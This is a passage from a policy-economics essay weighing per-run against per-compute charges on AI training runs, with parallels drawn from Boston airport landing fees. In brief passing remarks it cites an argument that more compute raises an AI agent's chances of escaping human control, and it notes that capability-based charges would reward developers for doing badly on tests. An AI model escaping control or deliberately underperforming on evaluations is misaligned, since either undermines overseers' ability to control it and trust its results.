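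In their model, a company that pays c per FLOP and faces no cap uses

x = (m/c)^(1/(m + 1))

FLOP, where m measures how quickly the model's error falls as compute grows. With allowances trading at a price of s per FLOP, it uses

x = (m/(c + s))^(1/(m + 1))

The price of an allowance adds to the cost of compute just as a charge would. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the second formula, because each extra FLOP a company uses leaves it with one fewer allowance to sell. When m is 0.1 and s is 20% of c, compute falls by about 15%.

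But the proposed rule for handing out allowances weakens this result. Each company's allocation would be proportional to its FLOP times a benchmark for watts per FLOP. If a company expects that using more compute this year will bring it more free allowances later, an extra FLOP costs it less than c + s. The proofs leave out this effect because they treat the allocation as fixed. As designed, the system would more reliably reward companies for using less power per FLOP than for using fewer FLOP.

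Bornstein and Bedi's proposed cap would also apply only to inference, because they consider a cap on all FLOP "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". The allowances would affect training runs only indirectly, through the developer's profits from selling access to its models and through any chips it moved between inference and training.

### Paying less without training less

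Faivre and Cen list three ways a company can respond to a tax on an activity: do less of it, switch to something else, or pass the cost on to customers. The model includes only the first response.

Proponents most want developers to switch to more efficient algorithms. With a 20% charge, an algorithm that saves a dollar's worth of compute saves the developer $1.20. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of this incentive. US export controls kept it from buying the best chips, and it built models that activate only part of their parameters for each token and compress some of what they hold in memory. Its models performed about as well as leading ones at a fraction of the cost. The example is suggestive, but export controls restrict which chips a company can buy, which isn't quite the same as making all compute more expensive. Companies with plenty of chips also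 have reasons to economise. Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, which Bornstein and Bedi attribute partly to the cost of electricity and water.

In the model here, the base of a compute tax does not shrink as training grows more efficient, contrary to what Gordon and Patel expect. If an algorithm gives the same result with half the compute, a developer with a fixed budget buys as much compute as before and gets better models. A developer with a flexible budget doubles the number of runs, because each has become more worthwhile. This is Jevons' paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. A developer that only wanted to reach one level of performance would use less compute, as Gordon and Patel expect. The record so far fits Jevons better, since the energy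 used to train leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020, according to figures that Bornstein and Bedi take from the research group Epoch AI.

A charge on training alone would encourage developers to use more compute at inference, for example by letting a model reason longer before it answers. A cap on inference would encourage them to use more in training instead. Halving a model's parameters halves the compute for each answer, and training the smaller model on two and a half times as many tokens can make up for some of the lost performance. Training then takes 25% more compute overall. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, their figure for OpenAI, that comes to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP of inference a year, seven times California's threshold for a single frontier model.

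A developer may also change which hardware it uses or who owns it. A tax on purchases of data-centre compute gives large companies a reason to build their own data centres, which is why Faivre and Cen would extend it to internal use. If a charge applies only above a size threshold, companies have a reason to restructure to stay just below it. If the charge covered only listed AI chips, some developers could move work to unlisted chips.

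Finally, companies may move their computation to another state or country, as Faivre and Cen warn. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and chose free allowances partly to prevent it. Under a compute charge, the saving from moving a run grows with its compute. With a 20% charge, moving a $100 million run abroad saves $20 million, and moving a $1 million experiment saves $200,000. Avoiding a per-run charge of $5 million would save $5 million in either case. If moving a run has some fixed cost, a compute charge would drive away the large runs first, which might be the ones a government most wants to supervise.

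### The objections

Economist Brian Albrecht's article *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026) relies on the same production-efficiency result as Korinek and Lockwood. Drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use compute, so a tax on it makes them more expensive. Albrecht adds that taxing capital tends to hurt workers, because if investors can easily put their money elsewhere, they do, and the workers who would have used the equipment earn less.

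Korinek and Lockwood themselves describe an exception. They cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2025 that when redistributing income is costly, it can be worth a government giving up some efficiency in production to steer companies towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Lockwood think similar reasoning holds for taxes on compute and tokens. The economist Simon Johnson seems to have something like this in mind when he calls a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", in a remark to the *Wall Street Journal* that Albrecht quotes. Steering no longer works once AI has made most labour nearly worthless.

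The production-efficiency result is also about taxes that raise revenue. Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they don't analyse taxes meant to correct harm, and their list of lessons for today's economy includes taxing negative externalities. Albrecht does consider corrective charges, and thinks the right one may be a subsidy. Companies that make and use more chips learn things that lower costs for others, and a technology with as many uses as AI produces benefits that its developers can't charge for. He doesn't argue strongly for a subsidy, because some of the learning may stay inside Nvidia, the main chipmaker, and he is sceptical of arguments from externalities in general. The disagreement is about whether one more unit of compute does outsiders more harm than good, which neither side has measured.

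Albrecht objects that nobody can define taxable compute. A narrow definition lets companies avoid the tax by relabeling what they do, and a broad one taxes video games and phones. This is a serious objection, but lawmakers have already had to define compute to regulate AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez note that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order (since revoked) both used training compute as a proxy for a model's risk. They also note that large cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it is for training or inference. A high threshold would exempt phones and games, but it would lead to the restructuring that Faivre and Cen describe.

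Several critics doubt that the revenue would justify the tax. Korinek has said that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money", and Albrecht points out that a tax on a narrow base needs a high rate to raise much revenue, while the waste from a tax grows with the square of the rate. The example developer roughly fits this pattern. Doubling the charge from 20% to 40% raises the net loss from $17 million to $49 million, but revenue only from $83 million to $122 million. Gordon and Patel would instead tax capital income more effectively, because they expect most of AI's gains to go to capital. They cite estimates by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which even the most favourable AI scenario leaves US federal debt near 126% of GDP in 2056, up from 101% now.

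*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that works on technology policy, makes four objections to the tax. First, it would slow productivity growth, which the Congressional Budget Office already expects to be only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. Second, it would send investment abroad, probably to Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, and do little to slow AI worldwide. Third, it would not protect the tax base, since labour's share of income would have to drop by 5 percentage points in a single year before revenue fell. Fourth, mass unemployment is very unlikely.

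The last two objections matter only if the tax is meant to replace revenue from wages. They also rely on past trends, in which labour's share fell by about 0.1 points a year, but supporters of the tax fear that AI will break with those trends. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* criticises supporters for overconfident predictions about technology, but ITIF's confidence about jobs seems open to the same criticism.

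Irwin, Wu and Barez accept that high taxes influence where innovative companies settle. They reply that a government could exempt small firms and phase the tax in only when AI profits become very large, and that a tax collected where customers are is hard to escape by moving a data centre. The exemption and phase-in could also work for a charge on training, but the point about customers doesn't apply, because training has no local customers and a developer can do it almost anywhere with power and chips.

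### The debate in late 2026

*A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report in May, quotes Korinek as saying that the compute tax had been a topic for "very select circles" half a year earlier. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, wanted the revenue to go directly to the public. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, preferred to correct the existing tax code, under which a company pays less in total if it replaces its workers with machines. *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that by late June progressives in Congress were floating plans ranging from a token tax to a tax on the energy that data centres use.

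After the November elections, several senators had proposals for heavier taxes on data centres. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes a draft from Senator Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, with the rate still undecided, and a proposal from Senator Ruben Gallego for a tax of 10% of gross revenue. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Akin doubts that Wyden's whole package will pass as drafted and thinks the parts that remove existing tax breaks are more likely to. President Trump promised "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres in other countries, but he gave no details and had not yet told his officials, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. Such a tax would make moving abroad to escape a domestic compute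 charge less attractive.

If data-centre operators passed on all of a 10% tax on their revenue, their prices would rise by about 11%. The example developer would then make 30 runs if its budget were fixed, or 27 if it were flexible, each with $18 million of compute. A developer that trains in its own data centres pays no rent, so the tax might not affect its training runs unless the law assigned a value to compute that a company supplies to itself.

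## Which charge reduces harm, and when

Both charges cost the developer more than the government collects, so unless the revenue is the point, they are only worth having if they prevent harm. How much they prevent depends on how the harm from a run grows with its size. Suppose that the harm one run does to other people is proportional to C^g. If g is 0, every run does the same harm, however large it is. If g is 1, a run with twice the compute does twice the harm, and if g is 2, it does four times the harm. The total for all of a developer's runs is then proportional to

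N × C^g

### Total harm under each charge

Without a charge, the example developer makes 30 runs with $20 million of compute each. If its budget stays fixed, the $5 million per-run charge leads it to make 20 runs with $30 million of compute each, and the 20% compute charge leads it to make 30 runs with $16.7 million each. Both charges raise $100 million. The table shows total harm in arbitrary units, so values can be compared only within a row.

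| g | No charge | Per-run charge, fixed budget | Compute charge, fixed budget | Per-run charge, flexible budget | Compute charge, flexible budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 16 | 25 |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 500 | 490 | 417 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 8,300 | 14,700 | 6,900 |

With a fixed budget, the per-run charge reduces harm more than the compute charge does if g is below about 0.69. (The two leave equal harm when 20 × 30^g = 30 × 16.7^g, or 1.8^g = 1.5.) Between 0.69 and 1, the per-run charge still reduces harm, but by less than the compute charge. Above 1, it increases harm, because making runs 50% larger adds more harm than making a third fewer of them removes.

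A developer that can spend less on training cuts its runs further, which helps the per-run charge. Their number is then proportional to (k + F)^(−1.5) and their size to k + F, so total harm is proportional to

(k + F)^(g − 1.5)

and the charge raises harm only if g exceeds 1.5. The point at which the two charges do equally well hardly moves, from 0.69 to 0.72.

The compute charge doesn't raise harm anywhere in the table, but it doesn't reduce harm when g is 0 and the budget is fixed. A 20% compute charge also shrinks the run of the developer that makes only one, which reduces harm by 26% if g is 1 and by 46% if g is 2. A per-run charge leaves that harm unchanged.

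A charge is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the net loss it causes, which for the flexible budget was about $28 million with the per-run charge and $17 million with the compute charge. If g is 0, the per-run charge prevents nearly 14 runs, so it is worthwhile if each run does more than about $2.1 million of harm. The compute charge prevents only 5, so each would have to do at least $3.3 million. If g is 1, the per-run charge is worthwhile if a $20 million run does at least about $5.2 million of harm, while the compute charge is worthwhile if that run does at least $1.8 million.

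Real developers make runs of very different sizes, which makes g matter more. For the developer with 100 experiments at $1 million each and a final run at $100 million, the experiments cause 99% of the harm if g is 0, half if g is 1, and 1% if g is 2. The per-run charge collects 99% of its revenue from the experiments in every case, so it is poorly targeted unless g is close to 0.

### Review time and electricity

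The exponent g depends on which harm the government wants to reduce. For a regulator's workload, g is probably near 0, since reading a developer's safety documents takes about as long for a small model as for a large one. Larger models can also do more things that need testing, which would push g somewhat above 0. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (median projections). It also forecasts that the yearly increase will keep growing, and warns that this could strain governments' capacity to enforce their rules. A per-run charge would reduce the workload only if making fewer runs also meant releasing fewer models, because regulators review models and most runs are experiments.

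For electricity, g is close to 1, because power use on a given type of chip rises roughly in proportion to compute, so a compute charge is clearly the better choice. But a charge on training alone would apply to only part of the electricity. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about one unit of training compute to four of inference, which would leave about 80% of the compute outside the charge. The paper also predicts that inference's share will grow.

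Dangerous capability is much harder to fit into the formula, which adds up the harm from each run. That makes sense for power bills, but the danger may come mostly from the most capable model anyone has trained. If only the largest run matters, the per-run charge increases the danger by raising that run from $20 million to $30 million of compute, and a flexible budget doesn't help. The compute charge lowers it to $16.7 million. Even an enormous run may add very little danger if it only matches what another company trained last year.

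### Does danger grow with training compute?

There is good evidence that models trained with more compute tend to know more dangerous things. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared the training compute of chat models with their scores on safety benchmarks. They took compute from public figures or estimated it at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology, the rank correlation was about 91%. Models with more compute therefore usually score higher, but a rank correlation doesn't show how much higher. Any g above 0 could produce this correlation.

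*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is a better guide to the size of g. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share nearly the same training methods. It estimates that time horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon nearly three times as long.

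If harm were proportional to time horizon, g would be 0.45 and the per-run charge would be better. If harm rose with the square of the horizon, g would be about 0.9, which favours the compute charge. Nobody knows how to convert hours of software work into expected harm, so the estimate can't show which charge is better. It is also based on only two model families, and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models.

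Whitfill and colleagues also estimate, with a wide margin of error, that each year's improvement in algorithms has the same effect as using about 3.5 times as much compute. With the exponent of 0.45, this means that the time horizon from a run of fixed size would grow by about 75% a year. If danger rises with time horizon, a charge per FLOP set to match today's danger would soon be too low.

The result for persuasion is very different. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. Each tenfold increase in compute moved opinions by a further 1.6 percentage points. For a model that already moves opinions by 10 points, that corresponds to a g of only about 0.06.

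Training after the main run affected persuasiveness more than compute did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same compute but different later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. They also raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, by having a second model choose its most persuasive replies. Neither charge would do much to reduce this kind of persuasion, since a small developer could reproduce it with one cheap run.

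The case for a high g concerns loss of control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that more compute makes an AI agent more likely to have the skills to escape human control, and increases the damage it could do afterwards. Expected harm is probability times damage, so their exponents add. If each grew with compute to the power of 0.6, g would be 1.2. The argument is plausible, but no measurements support it.

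Other harms may shrink with compute. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, although malicious users can do more damage with them. If accidents were the main concern, g could be negative. With a fixed budget, a compute charge would then increase harm by making every run smaller.

### Compute used after training

Most writers who defend training compute as a measure of risk see it as a way to pick out models for closer inspection. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it "a very crude proxy for risk" and recommends using it only as an initial filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is an imperfect proxy for risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies to critics that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models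 directly, and that requiring developers of large models to register has little downside.

Compute must track danger more closely when it is used to set a charge than when it is used as a filter. A filter works if nearly all dangerous models are above the compute threshold, and its mistakes lead to some extra paperwork. A compute charge is meant to change how large each run is, so it must roughly reflect how danger differs between a $20 million run and a $30 million one.

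Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, have made this question harder. They use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute performs about as well as one trained with roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) has a similar example, in which repeated sampling and longer reasoning replace 99% of the training compute.

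Ord adds that many techniques reach a point beyond which more inference doesn't help, although he expected developers to keep pushing that point back. Training compute also still matters under his rule, because ten times the training improves a model as much as it did before. But a charge on training compute doesn't cover inference, so it gives developers a reason to move their spending there. A per-run charge doesn't cover inference either, but it gives them less reason to shift because it doesn't penalise larger training runs.

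Some dangerous models may not need much compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists specialised models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of regulating AI through compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and that developers can train small models to imitate larger ones. It also quotes Hooker, a critic of fixed compute thresholds, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *The LLM Mirage* (2026) cites earlier warnings that equating training compute with reasoning ability is a category error.

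g may still be above 0 for dangerous capability. Within one family of models used in one way, more training compute reliably makes a model better at most things. The link between compute and capability is much weaker across models that different companies have trained and used in different ways, and a charge would have to apply to all these models.

### Fewer, larger runs: easier to watch or bigger jumps?

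A per-run charge might still help limit dangerous capabilities if a few large runs are easier to oversee than many small ones. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why this seemed true when progress came mainly from larger training runs. Such runs need so many chips and so much power that a government can find out who is conducting them. Their results are fairly predictable from the inputs, so regulators can prepare, and the burden falls on a few companies that can afford it. Caputo worries that these advantages are disappearing as more companies find other routes to advanced capabilities. Ord makes the related point that a developer can spread inference across many sites but gains a lot from training in one place.

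A charge that favours large runs would work against this dispersal, at least slightly. An inspector with a fixed number of staff could also spend 50% longer on each run if there were 20 runs instead of 30.

The opposing argument is that larger runs bring larger jumps in capability. A developer that makes many runs of gradually increasing size sees problems in weaker models first. If it skips some of those runs, it learns less before it trains the next model. Caputo acknowledges that models occasionally show abilities that nobody predicted, and this is more likely with a bigger increase in size. Larger runs also get less checking per unit of compute. The example developer spends $10 million preparing and testing each run with or without the per-run charge, but the charge raises the compute in each run from $20 million to $30 million.

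If the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues holds, a run with 50% more compute has a time horizon about 20% longer, which seems modest next to the improvement developers get every year from better algorithms. A $20 million charge, which triples the size of each run, would lengthen the horizon by about 65%.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from models already in use and accumulates for as long as they stay in use. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger, unfamiliar model and depends on how much capability the advance adds. In an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, Gan assumes that each source contributes half.

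Step hazard alone does not support the case against large runs. In Gan's equations, one large step carries the same step hazard as two half-size steps over the same range, provided that safety researchers know as much in both cases. Hazard falls with time, because each month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8%. The developer that makes 20 runs of 18 days takes as long as one that makes 30 runs of 12 days, so the model would give them the same hazard. To show that large jumps are worse, Gan would have to assume that researchers learn more when they have intermediate models to study, or that danger rises faster than the size of the jump. Both assumptions seem reasonable as a description of how engineers find faults, but the model contains neither.

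Gan's model gives more support to charges that slow everyone down, although the effect is smaller than one might expect. If a lab halves the share of its compute it devotes to capability research, the most dangerous period of development lasts 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing. Delay isn't always safer, because people would just live with dangerous models for longer if safety researchers learned nothing during the extra months.

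### Charging for runs and compute together

A government generally can't get both the number and the size of runs right with a single rate. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, proved a version of this for factories. In their model, identical firms enter an industry until none makes a profit, and each produces the output at which its average cost is lowest. A tax of $10 per tonne raises average cost by $10 at every level of output, so the output with the lowest average cost stays the same. The tax reduces the number of firms but doesn't change their size.

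A tax per tonne works well if pollution depends only on the industry's total output. But suppose that starting a steel furnace causes a lot of smoke however much steel the firm then makes. Fewer, larger firms would do less harm, but no tax per tonne will bring them about, so the industry ends up with firms of the wrong size and usually the wrong number of them. Carlton and Loury propose a two-part charge, with a tax per tonne equal to the harm from one more tonne and a fixed sum per firm equal to the firm's total harm minus what it pays in the tax per tonne.

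A compute charge does change the size of runs in the example, because the developer cares about more than its total compute, but the same solution applies. If a run's harm is proportional to C^g, the compute part of the charge should collect a share g of that harm and the per-run part should collect the rest. For a run with $20 million of compute that does $6 million of harm, the charges are:

| g | Charge per run | Charge on compute |
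|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 million | None |
| 2/3 | $2 million | 20% |
| 1 | None | 30% |
| 2 | None | 60%, with the first $10 million of compute exempt |

When g is above 1, the compute charge alone would collect more than the harm, so the fixed part has to be negative. Carlton and Loury suggest exempting part of the firm's output instead of paying it a subsidy, because the firm could collect a subsidy while producing nothing. The exempt share is 1 − 1/g, or half when g is 2.

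In the row for two-thirds, the charges raise both k and p by 20%. Compute stays at two-thirds of the cost of a run, so the developer keeps its runs at $20 million of compute. With a fixed budget it makes 25 of them instead of 30, and with a flexible budget about 19. In the flexible case, harm falls from $180 million to $114 million, and the government collects the same $114 million. The $66 million reduction in harm exceeds the net loss of about $29 million from other effects, so the charge is worth having. The right charge would make runs larger if g were below two-thirds and smaller if g were above it.

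Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, objected that Carlton and Loury had taxed output, such as steel, rather than the pollution from making it. If the government taxes smoke directly, small firms choose the right size without a fixed charge and have a reason to fit filters or buy cleaner fuel. A tax on steel gives them no such reason, with or without a fixed charge. A charge on compute has the same weakness, because a developer that removes instructions for making pathogens from its training data pays as much as one that leaves them in.

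Regulators can't charge for danger directly because nobody can measure it that way. A charge based on capability test results would come closer, but it would also give developers a reason to do badly on the tests.

Spulber accepts that a two-part charge is necessary when firms are large. A large polluter's emissions can raise the harm from each further unit, so taxing all its emissions at the rate for the last unit would charge it more than the harm it adds and discourage it from entering the industry. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so this exception may well apply to them.

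He also shows that if a government limits each firm's pollution but charges nothing, too many firms enter and total pollution exceeds the best level, because firms don't pay for the harm they still do. A legal maximum on the size of each training run, with no charge, could likewise leave developers making too many runs just below the maximum.

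## Evidence from airport landing fees and nuclear reactor fees

Airlines choose between many small flights and a few large ones, and power companies can build a nuclear plant from many small reactors or a few large ones. Fixed charges have played a part in both choices, which makes them fairly close parallels to a per-run charge on AI developers. Boston's airport charged a fixed sum for every landing for six months in 1988, and there is some record of what aircraft operators did. The US nuclear regulator calculated what its fixed fee would cost small reactors and changed the fee before any of them had to pay it. Its reasoning is useful for designing a charge but isn't evidence of how anyone would respond to one.

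### Landing fees based on weight

Most airports charge landing fees based on aircraft weight. Until July 1988, Boston's Logan airport charged $1.31 per 1,000 pounds, with a minimum of $25. Ten aircraft of 60,000 pounds each therefore paid a total of $786, the same as one aircraft of 600,000 pounds. But the ten small aircraft used the runway ten times, and at busy hours each landing delays the aircraft waiting behind it.

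The time a landing takes up on the runway depends very little on the aircraft's weight. Large aircraft need more space behind them because they create more turbulence, but *Massport's Program for Airport Capacity Efficiency* (1988), by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, still concludes that weight-based fees charge large aircraft too much and small ones too little. Wear on the airfield rises with weight, but the cost is small. The staff cite an estimate that in the mid-1970s an airline flight added about $12 to an airport's costs for each takeoff or landing, and a private flight added almost nothing.

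A weight-based landing fee works much like a charge per unit of compute. It rises in proportion to each aircraft's weight, so the total doesn't depend on how many aircraft share that weight. An airline can therefore split its passengers among smaller aircraft and offer more departure times without paying more in landing fees. Schorr (2006), in *Essays on Airport and Airway Congestion*, an MIT doctoral thesis, traces this argument to a 1969 article by Levine. Schorr also repeats an example from Mark Kahan, an airline executive, who counted more than sixteen flights a day between New York's LaGuardia airport and Raleigh-Durham, averaging fewer than 30 passengers each. Kahan blamed weight-based fees and federal taxes. They probably contributed, but passengers like frequent flights, so airlines would have some reason to offer them under any fee.

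The harm in this case is delay. At a busy hour, a small aircraft holds up everyone behind it for nearly as long as a large one does, so g, the exponent that links harm to size, is close to 0, and a fixed charge per landing is suitable. The Federal Trade Commission staff favoured a fee with one part based on weight, to cover wear on the airfield, and another for delay, which would be higher at busy times. Harm from training runs may not follow the same pattern, so even a complete success at Logan would not show that a per-run charge makes AI development safer.

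### Boston's charge per landing

On 1 July 1988 the Massachusetts Port Authority (Massport), the state agency that runs Logan, began to charge $91.78 per landing plus $0.5417 per 1,000 pounds. The fullest account of what followed is the First Circuit's *New England Legal Foundation v. Massachusetts Port Authority* (1989), a decision of the federal appeals court for New England. It gives Massport's own estimates of the change. The fee for a Beechcraft 1900, a small commuter aircraft, would rise from $25 to $101.47, and the fee for a Boeing 747 would fall from $823.99 to $450.31. (These sums imply a rate of 57 cents per 1,000 pounds, slightly more than the rate Massport adopted.)

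The 747's landing fee had been 33 times the Beechcraft's, and the new fee would reduce that ratio to 4.4. The Alchian–Allen effect comes from this kind of change in relative prices, which is far bigger here than in the developer example. But landing fees are only one of the costs of a flight, so the ratio between the two flights' total costs changed by much less.

Massport replaced part of its old landing fee with a fixed charge and expected to collect the same total revenue as before. Any aircraft heavier than about 119,000 pounds paid less than it had under the old fee. The equivalent for AI would be a government that cut an existing compute charge and made up the revenue with a per-run charge. This would favour large runs more strongly than adding a per-run charge and leaving the compute charge unchanged.

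Flights from small communities that depended on Logan for their air service could apply for an exemption and pay only the old minimum of $25. Massport granted 16 of these requests in the first two months.

According to Massport's figures, before the change the large airlines made 60% of Logan's takeoffs and landings and carried 94% of its passengers. Commuter airlines made 30% and carried 5%. General aviation (private and business flying) made 10% and carried less than 1%. Massport assumed that the new fee would remove 5% of all flights, all of them in general aviation, which would lose half its flights.

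Using that assumption and a slightly earlier version of the fee, the Federal Trade Commission staff calculated that the average delay on days with poor visibility, when Logan can handle fewer landings, would fall from 26 minutes to 15. Removing 5% of the flights would remove 45% of the delay, because each flight removed from a crowded airport shortens the wait for all the flights behind it. The staff valued the time saved at about $12,800 a day, using a cautious $5 an hour, and the loss to the private flyers who stayed away at about $2,100 a day. They also assumed that airlines would not change their number of flights, so the calculation leaves out a switch to fewer and larger aircraft, the response that matters most for the parallel with AI.

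### What aircraft operators did

An administrative law judge who investigated the fee for the US Transportation Department found that general aviation at Logan fell "substantially" after the fee took effect, and expected further declines. The First Circuit repeats the finding of a substantial decline but doesn't give a number of flights.

The commuter airlines hardly changed their service, although the judge estimated that the fee would cost them an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, more than their combined profits of $3.1 million. He thought they would probably pass this on through an average fare increase of $3.02, which would deter few passengers. Some airlines had dropped or slightly reduced services, but he did not expect the fee to reduce commuter flying at Logan significantly.

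The difference probably comes from the alternatives each group had. Private pilots could use Hanscom Field, a smaller airport near Boston that Massport also runs. About half of the commuter airlines' passengers were connecting to other flights at Logan, and Hanscom didn't offer those connections. AI developers would probably differ in the same way. A company that only fine-tunes models may be able to use someone else's models instead, while one that needs experiments to prepare its next large model has no good substitute for them.

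Massport said that the fee had reduced delays. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rules Against Boston Airport Fee Plan Favoring Big Planes* (1988), its spokesman said that 86.4% of flights were on time in September 1988, up from 69.5% a year earlier, and that Logan had moved from below the national average to above it. The comparison with the national average rules out some other explanations, such as a good month for the whole country. But Massport was an interested party, the figures compare only single months, and Boston's weather alone could account for much of the improvement. Still, a small drop in flights could plausibly produce a large improvement, given how delays build up at a crowded airport.

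Logan therefore provides real, though unmeasured, evidence that a fixed charge reduces the number of small users, but almost none that it leads the remaining users to choose larger units. The average aircraft at Logan must have become somewhat larger as private flights left, but this could happen without any airline changing its aircraft. The fee also lasted less than six months, and Schorr notes that airlines cannot substantially change their mix of aircraft in the short run. An AI developer could change the size of its next run much more quickly, as long as it had the chips.

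Traffic at Logan after Massport withdrew the fee is also weak evidence of the fee's effect. By 1997, small commuter and general-aviation aircraft made half of the airport's takeoffs and landings, according to the Boston Fed's *Playing the Pieces of New England's Airport System*. This share was almost twice that at most major airports and higher than the 40% in Massport's figures from before the fixed charge. The return to weight-based fees may have contributed to the increase, but so may any growth in commuter flying over those years.

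### Why the fee was withdrawn

Private pilots and commuter airlines tended to see the plan as a way to get rid of them, the Christian Science Monitor reported. They complained to the Transportation Department and sued in federal court. A district judge upheld the fee two days before it took effect, but the Department's investigation reached the opposite conclusion. In December 1988 the Department gave Massport seven days to withdraw the fee or lose its eligibility for $10.2 million in federal grants. Massport went back to charging by weight and appealed. In August 1989 the First Circuit ruled for the Department.

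The Department did not object to fixed charges as such. It accepted that an airport may set reasonable, non-discriminatory fees even if some kinds of users then fly less. Its main objection was to how Massport had divided its costs, treating 63% of the costs of landing operations as depending on the number of landings and only 37% as depending on weight. For example, Massport had charged for fire and rescue equipment entirely by the landing, although federal rules require more of this equipment at airports that serve larger aircraft. The Department also thought that Massport had let the value of a runway slot to other aircraft influence how it divided its ordinary costs.

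A study commissioned by the pilots' association estimated that 16.4% of costs depended on the number of landings, and a study for the commuter airlines estimated 10.3%. If Massport had used those shares, the fixed part of the fee would have been roughly $24 or $15 instead of $91.78. So a fixed charge that recovers costs can vary about sixfold with the accounting, even when everyone agrees on the total.

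The administrative law judge went further than the Department, which did not consider Massport's motives. He said that the plan "went in search of an economic theory to justify its existence" and inferred that its main purpose was to drive small aircraft away. The First Circuit gave weight to the fact that the new fee raised no extra money. This made the fee look like an attempt to control air traffic, which federal law reserves for the federal government, instead of an attempt to recover costs.

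An AI regulator that is only allowed to recover its costs could face the same objection if it set a per-run charge to change what developers do. It would have to show which of its costs are fixed per run and which grow with compute. A legislature that openly imposed the charge as a corrective tax would not have to show this.

In 2008 the Transportation Department amended its policy on airport fees to say explicitly that an airport may charge a two-part landing fee, with one part per landing and another based on weight, if the fee is reasonable and does not discriminate unjustly. The airlines' trade association challenged the amendment, and a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in 2010. The ruling settled the legal question but provided no new evidence about how airlines respond to such fees.

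### Models of fees and aircraft size

Wei (2006), in *Impact of landing fees on airlines’ choice of aircraft size*, used game theory to predict the response that Logan's fee did not last long enough to reveal. Two identical airlines compete on one route. Each chooses the size of its aircraft and its number of daily flights, and the solution is a pair of choices from which neither airline would gain by departing alone. A working version, *Impact of Landing Fee Policy on Airlines’ Service Decisions, Financial Performance*, gives the figures for an invented route of 1,000 miles with a fixed fare of $100. The airport adds a fixed sum per flight to the usual fees:

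| Extra fee per flight | Seats per aircraft | Flights per day, each airline | Share of seats filled | Profit, each airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 160 | 7 | 58% | $3.24 million |
| $1,000 | 200 | 5 | 65% | $3.06 million |
| $3,000 | 260 | 3 | 84% | $2.68 million |

The effect is in the same direction as in the developer example, but smaller. The working paper's costs imply that a flight cost about $4,300 without the extra fee. A fee of $1,000, about 23% of that cost, makes aircraft 25% larger and reduces the number of flights by 29%. In the developer example, a charge equal to 17% of the cost of a run made runs 50% larger. Airlines in the model can also respond by filling more of their seats, which reduces the need for larger aircraft, and training runs have no obvious equivalent to this.

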